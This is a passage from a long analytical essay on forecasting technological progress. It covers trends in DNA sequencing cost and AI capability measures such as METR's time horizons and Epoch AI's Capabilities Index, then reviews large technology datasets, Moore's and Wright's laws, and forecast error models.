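In 2022 a rival, Ultima Genomics, had promised a $100 genome. Science's *A $100 genome?* (2022) noted that the price covered only chemicals, and quoted a critic who had found errors where the same base occurred just three times in a row. In October 2026 the company announced a system "enabling the $60 genome" (Ultima Genomics, 2026). A fall from $100 to $60 in a little over four years implies a halving time of about six years, close to the slow rate in NHGRI's data since 2015.

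Customers pay far more than $60. In August 2026 Human Longevity (2026) began offering clinical-grade sequencing to the public for $599. If the chemicals for this test cost $60, making them free would cut the price by only about a tenth.

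## AI capability across changes of method

DNA sequencing departed from its old trend when laboratories changed their method. AI developers changed their method in about 2024, and the main measures of AI capability have risen faster since then, though the change in trend was far smaller than in sequencing.

Until September 2024, developers improved language models mainly by enlarging the neural network and pretraining it on more text. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. That month, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Developers train such models further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They use the same technique to train agents,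 which use tools to carry out a task in many steps, for instance by running a program and reading its error messages.

The shift to reasoning models was large enough to test whether a functional measure follows a single trend when methods change. It was a less complete change than the transistor replacing the vacuum tube, because a reasoning model still begins as a pretrained model.

### Why percentage scores level off

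Most AI benchmarks report the share of questions a model answers correctly. When Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of reasoning across many academic fields, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools. The score rose about ninefold in 22 months. Another increase by the same factor would take it to 688%, so a score with a maximum of 100% can't keep growing exponentially.

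Such a score follows an S-curve even when the underlying progress is steady. Suppose that the odds of a correct answer, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones, grow exponentially. As the score rose from 8% to 74.2%, the odds rose 33-fold, from 0.087 to 2.9. If they rose another 33-fold over the next 22 months, the score would reach only 99%. The same rate of progress would produce a gain of 66 percentage points and then one of 25, so progress would appear to have slowed.

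The rate of progress between the two scores depends on what is measured. The score itself doubled about every 7 months and the odds of a correct answer about every 4.4 months, while the share of wrong answers halved about every 12 months. The starting score was also low by design. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the exam's makers kept questions that the best models of the time got wrong.

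Epoch AI explains that a benchmark can't distinguish a bad model from a terrible one if both score 0%, or a good model from an excellent one if both score 100%. It can compare models only while their scores are in between, and models now pass through that range quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found evaluations "outpaced by the progress they were built to measure". A test hard enough for reasoning models would have given most earlier models a score near zero, so single benchmarks are of little use for comparing the two methods.

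### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues introduced a measure with no upper limit, the length of task that an AI system can complete. Most of them worked at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

The researchers began with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Nearly all the rest were software tasks that take one minute to 30 hours, including seven machine learning research problems that the researchers rated at eight hours each.

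Next, the researchers timed skilled professionals with about five years' experience on most of the tasks and averaged the times of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks without usable timings, they estimated how long a person would need. Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

For each model they fitted a curve that links its chance of success, p, to the time t that a person needs:

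p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, p is 50% for any β. A model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86, for example, would succeed at 80% of 24-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks.

The last step was to plot each model's horizon against its release date. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Across all the frontier models, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

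The time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, not by how long the AI works on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Human time is a unit that stays the same whichever method produced the model, just as the lumen stayed the same across types of lamp.

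### How the slope changed

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and corrected or dropped some of the old ones. The table gives the doubling time in days on both versions.

| Models released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The first row is the same in both columns partly because METR reused its old estimates for the models from before 2023. That row also averages slower years with faster ones. The change is clearer in OpenAI's models alone. From GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-4 in March 2023, the horizon grew from two seconds to 3.5 minutes, doubling about every seven months. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, reached only about five minutes. GPT-5, a reasoning model released 15 months later, reached 214 minutes, doubling every 83 days. These estimates have wide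 margins of error. By mid-2024 a rival also had a slightly better model than GPT-4o, so the frontier as a whole changed less abruptly.

Some of that burst may come from the scale itself. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. OpenAI's models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and it accounts for nearly half of the doublings between the two.

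The easy stretch can't explain the speed since February 2025, when Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it with a horizon of 60 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a year later. On that estimate, the horizon doubled about every 97 days. The estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but even 5.3 hours would mean a doubling time of less than five months. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it would have reached only about three hours.

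Small differences in doubling time greatly change a forecast. The table projects the 12-hour horizon of February 2026 forward two years, using 167 working hours per month.

| Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon in February 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 11-fold | 130 hours (just over three working weeks) |
| Four months | 64-fold | 770 hours (nearly five working months) |
| 89 days | 295-fold | 3,500 hours (almost two working years) |

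A company that planned for the horizon in the first row and got the one in the third would have been wrong by a factor of 27. Even Cotra, an expert on these trends who now works at METR, was too cautious. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, she forecast 24 hours for the end of the year and gave an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours, and one more doubling in the remaining ten months would have reached her central forecast.

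METR published its latest update in November 2026. The title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and goes on to say that they are difficult to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. It gave the doubling time in the original plot as four months, which matches METR's January figure for models since 2023 but not the seven months in the 2025 paper.

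### Epoch AI's Capabilities Index

The Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, much as Nordhaus linked tests of computing machines. If two models have taken one test, and one of them has also taken a harder test, its scores on both show how much harder the second test is. Epoch AI gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, so that the expected score is

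1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch AI set the index's arbitrary scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. Each additional point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, so a linear rise in the index means the odds grow exponentially.

In data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by 6 points a year for models without reasoning and by 14 points a year for reasoning models. The trend line for reasoning models also started nearly five points higher, equal to about nine months of progress at the earlier rate. Extending the trend for models without reasoning gives about 144 points for June 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, a level that the earlier trend reaches only in 2029.

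Epoch AI sorted the models by type before fitting these two lines, which fixed the date of the break in advance. In an earlier analysis, it estimated the date from the data and found that scores rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterward. It also dated a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. April 2024 was five months before the release of o1-preview. Reasoning models are probably the main cause of the acceleration, but the rate of progress had begun to change before the public could use one.

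The index and the time horizon agree closely. The horizon doubled with every 3.8 points gained on the index between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and with every 3.7 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6. At that rate, a gain of 6 points a year corresponds to a doubling about every seven months, and 14 points a year to a doubling about every three months, which are the same two speeds that METR found. The acceleration is therefore unlikely to result from METR's choice of tasks, though both measures rely heavily on problems with checkable answers.

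The trend may have changed again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarised the finding as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research, as one would expect from Kurzweil's feedback argument. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

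Public scores fit it fairly well. Anthropic's best model gained about 13 points a year on the index from February 2024 to September 2025, and about 22 a year from then to June 2026. Part of the later gain came from catching up with OpenAI, whose best model had been three points ahead. Without those three points, the later rate would have been about 18 points a year.

### A benchmark without a change of slope

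Epoch AI's report of April 2026 looked for acceleration in four measures and found it in three. The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts WeirdML results into time horizons like METR's and finds that they doubled every 4.8 months from GPT-4 in June 2023 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

These horizons jumped without a lasting change in their growth rate. They doubled about every five months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more than tripled in the three months to o1-preview, and then doubled about every six and a half months. Kurzweil's argument predicts this pattern, in which a new method produces a jump and the long-run rate stays roughly the same. But the evidence is weak, because language models estimated how long people would need for the tasks, and GPT-4's horizon could be anything from 4 to 51 minutes.

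### Training compute

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training compute for frontier models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, doubling about every five or six months. The trend continued at first after the change of method. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4, a reasoning model that xAI released in July 2025, used about 24 times as much training compute as GPT-4 had in 2023, or about fourfold growth a year.

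But compute became a worse predictor of a model's capability. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, OpenAI's last large model without reasoning, yet GPT-5 scores 12 points higher on the Capabilities Index. A forecaster who tracked compute would have seen a smooth trend and missed the acceleration in capability.

Training compute is an input, like a lamp's fuel, so by Kurzweil's own argument it is the wrong variable to measure. It grew far faster than the price-performance of chips, so most of the growth came from longer training runs and bigger budgets, which companies cannot multiply indefinitely. It also leaves out the large amount of computation that reasoning models use while answering.

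### The price of a fixed level of performance

The closest analogue of Kurzweil's measure is the price of an answer of a given quality. Developers usually pay by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. According to Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2025, the price of using a model that matched GPT-3.5 on a broad test of knowledge fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. The amount a dollar could buy therefore grew about 19-fold per year, doubling in less than three months.

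Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score chosen. The price of matching GPT-4 on hard science questions fell about 40-fold a year. Most of the decline came from more efficient software, competition between sellers, and smaller models that matched older, larger ones. Cheaper chips contributed very little.

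These figures run only to early 2025, about six months after the first reasoning model, so they provide little evidence about the effect of the change of method. Reasoning models also made price per token a less useful measure. They may write thousands of tokens before a one-line answer, so the price of an answer can rise even as the price per token falls. A better series would track the price of a completed task. That series would still need regular updating, because people stop caring about the price of GPT-3.5's answers once much better ones are cheap.

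| Measure | Before reasoning models | Since reasoning models | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Doubled every 7 months (2019–23) | Doubled about every 3 months (2025–26) | Bent upward |
| Capabilities Index | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | Broke upward |
| WeirdML horizon | Doubled about every 5 months | Doubled about every 6.5 months, after a jump | Continued |
| Training compute | 4- to 5-fold a year | About 4-fold a year (2023–25) | Continued |
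| Price of fixed performance | Fell 9- to 900-fold a year | Too few data | Unclear |

The steadiest trend is in an input, and the only capability measure with a steady trend relies on estimates of how long tasks take humans. Progress accelerated on the two best measures of capability. As with sequencing, progress continued through the change of method, but forecasts based on the old trend would have been much too low.

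### Too few long tasks

METR's horizon estimates become less certain as models improve, because its collection has few tasks long enough that the newest models fail them. The revised version has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had completed timed attempts at only five of them. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The top of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is 12 times the bottom, a difference equal to more than a year of progress even if horizons double every four months.

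The growth rate is more certain than the individual horizons. Kwa and colleagues explain that if the tasks are too easy, every model's horizon will be too long, so the growth rate will barely change. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in the human times and for people's failed attempts. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

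The slope could still be biased if the people who attempted the hardest tasks were also the most skilled. They would finish faster than a typical professional, so METR would underestimate the length of those tasks and the horizons of the newest models. True growth would then be faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more of METR's data.

### The choice of tasks

Changing the tasks in the January 2026 revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which cut the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. The difference was larger on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days there, half the figure from their own tasks for 2024 models. They suspected that people had underestimated how long the easier bugs take to fix.

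A more serious objection is that a program can score all of METR's original tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. The new method may therefore have sped up progress much more on checkable work than on other work. Epoch AI accepts that its evidence of acceleration may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to verify.

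Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at a similar rate on them. Even the messier tasks could be scored by a program, so this result is weak evidence about work that needs judgement. METR later found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though the models' level of ability varied widely between fields.

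The newest models remain weak at that kind of work. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its index. Each result measures capability at one date, so neither rules out fast growth.

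*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from the Capabilities Index with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. The newest extrapolation, 26.7 hours, was 133 times OpenAI's estimate, which implies that OpenAI's estimate was about 12 minutes.

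Much of the gap may arise because METR and OpenAI time different people. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix faults in METR's code as the staff who maintained it. METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI times its own staff, this difference alone would reduce the unexplained gap from a factor of 33 to between 2 and 7. It would not explain Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations did. That finding is the stronger objection, but it rests on four months of data, and progress is often uneven over short periods even when the long-term trend holds.

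### Success rates and consistency

Kwa and colleagues also calculated the horizon at 80% success, which is closer than 50% to what most employers would accept from a worker. It was four to six times shorter than the horizon at 50%, but its doubling time was almost the same, at 204 days. The stricter standard therefore delays any forecast by a fixed period. A fivefold gap is 2.3 doublings, or about 16 months on the seven-month trend and 9 months on the four-month trend.

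Very high reliability is another matter. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* considers a model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, measured in human time. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is then

p = 2^(−t/T)

For a 50% horizon of 12 hours, this gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. METR's curve, with a fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, gives about three and a half minutes. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend but doesn't report it, because measuring it would take many more short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

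An average success rate also doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in the original measurements. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks it always completed could rely on it fully for those, instead of having to check everything.

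How failures are spread across tasks matters even more when a model has to do the same job repeatedly. Suppose two models each succeed at 95% of tasks on a single try. The first always fails at the same 5%, so it succeeds five times in a row at the other 95%. The second has a 5% chance of failing at any task on each try, so it succeeds five times in a row at only 77% of tasks. The two models have the same time horizon if their success rates are the same at every task length.

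A better average still makes the second model more reliable. If its chance of failing each attempt fell to 2.5%, it would succeed five times in a row on 88% of tasks. But a company that wants to let an agent work unchecked needs to know which kind of model it has, and it can't tell that from a rising time horizon.

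## What large collections of technology data show

Most of the six cases so far were chosen because the technology was famous. Lienhard's set of fourteen was an early attempt at a broader sample, and researchers have since assembled collections with dozens of series. Some of these series follow a function from one method to the next, which is what Kurzweil's claim is about, but most follow a single product for a few decades.

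### Tracking a function across devices

Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee of MIT came closest to testing the claim directly in *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (2008). They sorted technologies by whether each one handles matter, energy or information, and whether it transforms, transports, stores, exchanges or controls it. A truck transports matter, for example, and a battery stores energy. For each function they chose measures that divide what the user wants by something scarce, such as watt-hours per kilogram. They then looked for the best value at each date, whichever device achieved it, which gives an envelope curve.

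Koh and Magee had already applied this method to information technology in 2006. The 2008 paper covered energy technology, using eight measures, most of them going back to the nineteenth century. Information technology had improved by 19 to 37% a year, depending on the measure, and energy technology by 3 to 13%. They found no clear levelling off in either, and no sudden jump when one technology displaced another. For instance, the best batteries changed from lead-acid to lithium types, but energy per kilogram kept rising along much the same trend.

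This is good evidence for Kurzweil's second premise, that successive methods follow a single exponential curve. But the battery result depends on the measure. Up to 2005, no other type of battery stored more energy per dollar than lead-acid, so there was no change of method to test on price-performance, the kind of measure Kurzweil prefers.

The result also depends on what counts as storing energy. Koh and Magee left out fuel, though they noted that it was clearly superior to batteries. Petrol holds about 12,000 watt-hours per kilogram, more than 60 times as much as the best battery they list. There are good reasons to treat rechargeable batteries separately from petrol, but if Koh and Magee had included petrol, no battery would have appeared on the envelope.

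Plotting only the best value at each date also hides plateaus, because a technology that stops improving sets no new records and so adds no new points to the graph. A series on the top speed of human travel, for example, would end in 1969.

### Whether information technology has sped up

Koh and Magee described their six information series as roughly exponential. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011) and disagreed. The series cover storage, transmission and calculation, each measured with and without taking cost into account. They run from punch cards to optical disks, from single cables to optical cables, and from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Five of the six start in the nineteenth century.

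Instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale, Nagy and colleagues fitted a more flexible curve:

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here α and β set the level and the initial pace, and λ sets the shape. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. When λ is below zero, the curve goes vertical on a definite date, as Stine's speed curve did with λ at −1. The researchers also allowed for the fact that neighbouring records tend to fall on the same side of the trend. Ignoring this would make the estimates look more certain than they are.

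In all six series, λ was below zero by a statistically significant margin, so the researchers rejected the plain exponential in favor of the finding that information technology had improved faster than exponentially.

To see which faster curve fits best, Nagy and colleagues compared theirs with Kurzweil's double exponential and with two ordinary exponentials joined at a break like the one Nordhaus found around 1944. They scored each curve on how closely it fitted the data, with a penalty for every extra adjustable number. The joined exponentials scored better than Nagy's curve on five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than Nagy's on four. But the differences were too small to rank the three, and the researchers warned that a good fit to past data is an unreliable guide to the future.

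The choice of curve matters for forecasts. Kurzweil's formula for computing puts computation per dollar in 2050 about 50,000 times higher than a plain exponential with the same level and growth rate in 2000. Nagy and colleagues thought the broken line would probably forecast badly, because a trend that has changed once may change again. The objection is fair, but computing did go through such a change when growth in computation per dollar slowed after 2005. The data Nagy and colleagues used come from the 2006 paper and miss almost all of that slowdown.

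### Twenty-eight domains

Magee's group later widened its sample beyond information and energy. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) examined 28 "domains" and found that an exponential curve fitted the performance of every one. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) reported improvement rates of 3 to 65% a year. These are logarithmic rates, so the slowest domain doubled its performance in about 23 years and the fastest in about 13 months.

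Magee and colleagues treated a fit as good if its r², the share of the variation in the data that the fitted line accounts for, was above 0.7. A high r² is easy to get on a logarithmic scale. If a noiseless series grows at a steady rate for half the period and then stops growing, a straight line fitted to its logarithms has an r² of 0.80. If the growth rate doubles halfway through instead, r² is 0.97. The researchers also checked confidence intervals, but these show how precisely the data fix the average slope, not whether the slope changed. The finding therefore supports long-run growth in all 28 domains much better than it supports a constant rate.

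Basnet and Magee's model gives two reasons why one domain might improve twenty times as fast as another. The first is how strongly the parts of a device affect each other. An engineer who changes one part of an engine often has to change several others, because parts that carry power share loads and give off heat, and many do more than one job to save weight. Chip designers can more often improve one part without changing the rest. The second reason is how performance depends on size. Doubling the size of a blast furnace cuts costs by about 40%, while shrinking a transistor improves it in several ways. A forecaster could study both factors without seeing the device's past trend.

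The 28 domains are a poor test of Kurzweil's second premise. Basnet and Magee define a domain by both its function and the body of knowledge its devices use. A filament bulb and an LED both give light but rely on different physics, so they belong to different domains. A domain is therefore closer to one of Kurzweil's paradigms than to a chain of them. If single domains keep improving exponentially, that is evidence against his first premise, that each method levels off.

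### Moore's law and Wright's law

In forecasting research, "Moore's law" often means that the cost of any technology falls exponentially with time:

cost = B × e^(−mt)

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright had proposed that cost depends on experience instead. If x is the total number of units that makers have ever produced, Wright's law is

cost = B × x^(−w)

where w determines how much each doubling of production cuts the cost. On Moore's law a technology gets cheaper as the years pass. On Wright's law it gets cheaper only if people keep making it.

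*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested both laws and four others on 62 technologies. It used hindcasting, which means making a forecast from a past date using only the data up to then and comparing it with what happened. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's close behind. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law.

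The economist Devendra Sahal had explained in 1979 why the two laws might be hard to separate. If total production grows exponentially at rate g, then Wright's law turns into Moore's law, with

w = m/g

For example, suppose the logarithm of cost falls by 0.10 a year while the logarithm of total production rises by 0.30. Then w is one third, and cost falls by about 21% with each doubling of total production. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology in their collection, and that Sahal's formula predicted w well.

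Moore's law performed well on technologies whose production was growing, and the collection has few examples of falling production. That makes the result less reassuring for anyone extending a trend. If production stalls, the two laws give different forecasts, and we can't tell from the data which would be right.

Other evidence is mixed. Magee and colleagues found that performance kept growing exponentially even in domains where the number of patents did not, which suggests that progress doesn't depend closely on patenting. They concluded that Moore's law better describes long-term progress across many designs, and that Wright's law may suit a single design in one factory. The Second World War provides a different test because governments decided how many aircraft and guns to build largely without regard to price. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* cites a study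 of American military products from those years, in which growing experience and the passage of time each accounted for about half of the fall in cost. If that holds more widely, a technology whose production stopped growing would keep getting cheaper, but only about half as fast.

### How wrong a forecast is likely to be

A forecaster who extends a trend also needs to know how far off the answer might be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this out with a simple model. If y is the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, then

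y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Each year the logarithm changes by a steady amount μ, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper, plus a random shock n. The shocks have a standard deviation of K, which measures their typical size. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift.

In the random walk model, every shock to cost is permanent, so a technology that falls behind resumes its usual rate of progress from its new cost and does not tend to return to the old line. If costs instead scattered around a fixed line, a bad year would not affect the expected cost in later years. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts than the fixed line on average, especially over short periods. Most of their series are too short to test whether shocks are permanent for individual technologies, but the result is evidence against the idea that a late successor will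 make up for the delay.

Suppose that a forecaster has m years of past changes in cost and wants to predict the cost τ years ahead. If K is known, the typical error in the logarithm is

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The first term under the root comes from future shocks, which pile up. The second comes from uncertainty about the trend itself, since a slightly wrong slope does more damage the further one extends it. With K at 0.15, 20 years of data and a forecast 20 years ahead, this gives

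0.15 × √(20 + 400/20) = 0.15 × √40 ≈ 0.95

and e^0.95 is about 2.6. The true cost should be within a factor of 2.6 of the forecast, in either direction, about two times in three. With only five years of data the factor would be about 4.5.

These figures are too optimistic because they assume that each year's shock is independent of the last. When Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts, the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. The model matched the results much better when 63% of each shock carried over into the following year's change. With that correction, the typical error in the example rises from a factor of 2.6 to 3.6, and about one forecast in twenty should miss by a factor of more than 13.

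The table applies the simpler formula to five of the technologies, again with 20 years of data and a forecast 20 years ahead. The last column converts the error into the time the technology would take to change by that amount at its usual rate.

| Technology | Yearly fall in log of cost | Noise (K) | Typical error | Same error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, Japan | 0.03 | 0.05 | 1.4-fold | 11 |
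| Solar panels | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.6-fold | 9 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 4.6-fold | 3 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 11-fold | 5 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 190-fold | 6 |

Technologies that improve faster also have noisier costs. On average, K, the measure of this noise, rises by about 0.08 for every 0.10 added to the yearly fall in the logarithm of cost. A forecast of a fast technology's cost can therefore be wrong by an enormous factor even when the forecast of when it will reach a given cost is only a few years off. Forecasters can expect to predict when transistors will reach a given price more accurately than when beer will.

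Such error estimates can be too small when they are based only on data from before a trend breaks. The October 2007 forecast for DNA sequencing was nearly 170 times too high four years later. Even with correlated shocks, K has to be about 0.8 for a miss that large to be a one-in-twenty event, given six years of data. Farmer and Lafond's estimate is 0.83, but they calculated it from a series that includes the sudden fall after 2007. A forecaster in 2007 had seen only the steadier years of Sanger sequencing, so they would have estimated much less noise and been far too confident in the forecast. Farmer and Lafond accept that trends sometimes break, but argue that the breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. That seems to be right for most of their technologies.

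They also applied the correlated model to solar panels, using 33 years of data. Although the price had been falling by about 10% a year, they estimated a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Such a probability is much more useful than a single line on a chart, and Kurzweil's forecasts for computing don't include any. Lafond (2025), in *Forecasting technological progress*, reviews a decade of this work at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking.

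### Estimating a ceiling

One way to estimate where a technology will level off is to fit an S-curve to the data so far. In an Oxford thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) found that the standard ways of doing this underestimate the ceiling on average. This bias can remain even when the data cover the first 30% of the curve, and the estimates also vary widely. Early in an S-curve, random noise can easily look like the start of the slowdown.

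Wagenvoort uses simulation to correct the estimated ceiling. He fits a curve to the data, generates many artificial data sets from it with realistic noise, and fits a curve to each. The true ceiling of the artificial data is known, so the average shortfall in the fitted ceilings shows how much to raise the original estimate. When he applied this method to electric cars and solar power, the corrected curves suggested continued growth.

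He studied adoption, meaning how much of a technology people use, while Kurzweil's S-curves describe performance. The same statistical problem should arise with both, since the curves have the same shape. This problem would help explain why experts so often announce the end of a trend too early, but it does not support the claim that a successor will arrive once the real ceiling is reached.

The bias applies to ceilings that people infer from the curve alone. The limit of 683 lumens per watt for light doesn't depend on a fitted curve, so noise in the data can't change it.

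Adoption also affects the choice between Moore's law and Wright's. When adoption nears its ceiling, production usually stops growing exponentially, and Sahal's reason for expecting the two laws to agree no longer applies. Wagenvoort's forecast for solar power in 2050 has a median of about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year, with a 90% range from 13,000 to 470,000. Under Wright's law, the price of solar panels in 2050 will depend heavily on where in that range production ends up.

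### Which technologies get into the collections

| Collection | Length of series | Do the series cross a change of method? |
|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee, 8 measures of energy technology | Mostly over 100 years | Some do, such as batteries by weight |
| Nagy and colleagues (2011), 6 measures of information technology | Five start in the nineteenth century | Yes |
| Magee and colleagues, 28 domains | Varies | Mostly not, by definition |
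| Nagy and colleagues (2013), 62 technologies | 10 to 39 years | Rarely |
| Farmer and Lafond, 66 technologies | 8 to 79 years | Rarely, though DNA sequencing does |

Only the first two collections test Kurzweil's claim to any great extent. Together they contain 14 measures, which are not all independent. For example, storage per unit of volume and storage per dollar rose partly because of the same inventions. The three larger collections show that many technologies improve fairly steadily for a few decades, which is a different claim from Kurzweil's.

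The larger collections are also lopsided. Farmer and Lafond chose technologies mainly because data were available, and they class 43 of their 66 as chemicals, while only four are computer hardware or electronic components. Many of the chemical series come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they cover the post-war boom and stop just before the 1973 oil crisis, which made many of these chemicals more expensive to produce. A few more years of data might have made progress in these chemicals look much less regular.

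The 2013 collection includes only technologies that had at least ten years of unbroken data on both cost and production, and whose unit kept the same function throughout. These requirements are sensible, but they favour products that companies made in quantity for a long time. They exclude methods that failed early or that nobody bought, because those leave no such record.

Farmer and Lafond then removed 13 of their 66 technologies because the data did not show a clear improvement. These included crude oil, maize, gas pipelines and nuclear power, whose cost had risen. They wanted to study improving technologies, and they reported that their main results were not sensitive to which series they included. But they judged improvement from each complete series, which is a mild form of hindsight selection because no forecaster would have had the complete series at the time. In the 1960s, someone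 choosing between nuclear and solar power could not have known which would later meet the test.

These collections omit much of modern technology. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* reports that the domains researchers have measured cover less than 15% of US patents, and that hardly anyone has measured long-run performance in software or clinical medicine. The study fills the gap by estimating improvement rates for 1,757 domains from how central their patents are in the citation network. Its estimates run from 1.9% a year for devices that remove hair and wrinkles to 228.8% for a kind of network software. But the researchers tested the method on about 30 domains with measured performance, so its software estimates depend on the assumption that patents relate to progress in software as they do in those domains.

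## Whether the variable can be chosen in advance

Most series in the large collections follow a single product, so the six cases are still the most detailed evidence about what happens when a forecaster follows a function from one method to the next. The table compares how fast each quantity grew before a forecast with what happened afterwards.

| Variable | Methods crossed | Growth before the forecast | Effect of a new method | After the forecast |
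|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest land vehicle | Steam, piston, jet and rocket engines | 2.1% a year, 1803–1965 | Jets raised the record by about half, rockets by under 4% | 0.75% a year to 1997, then none |
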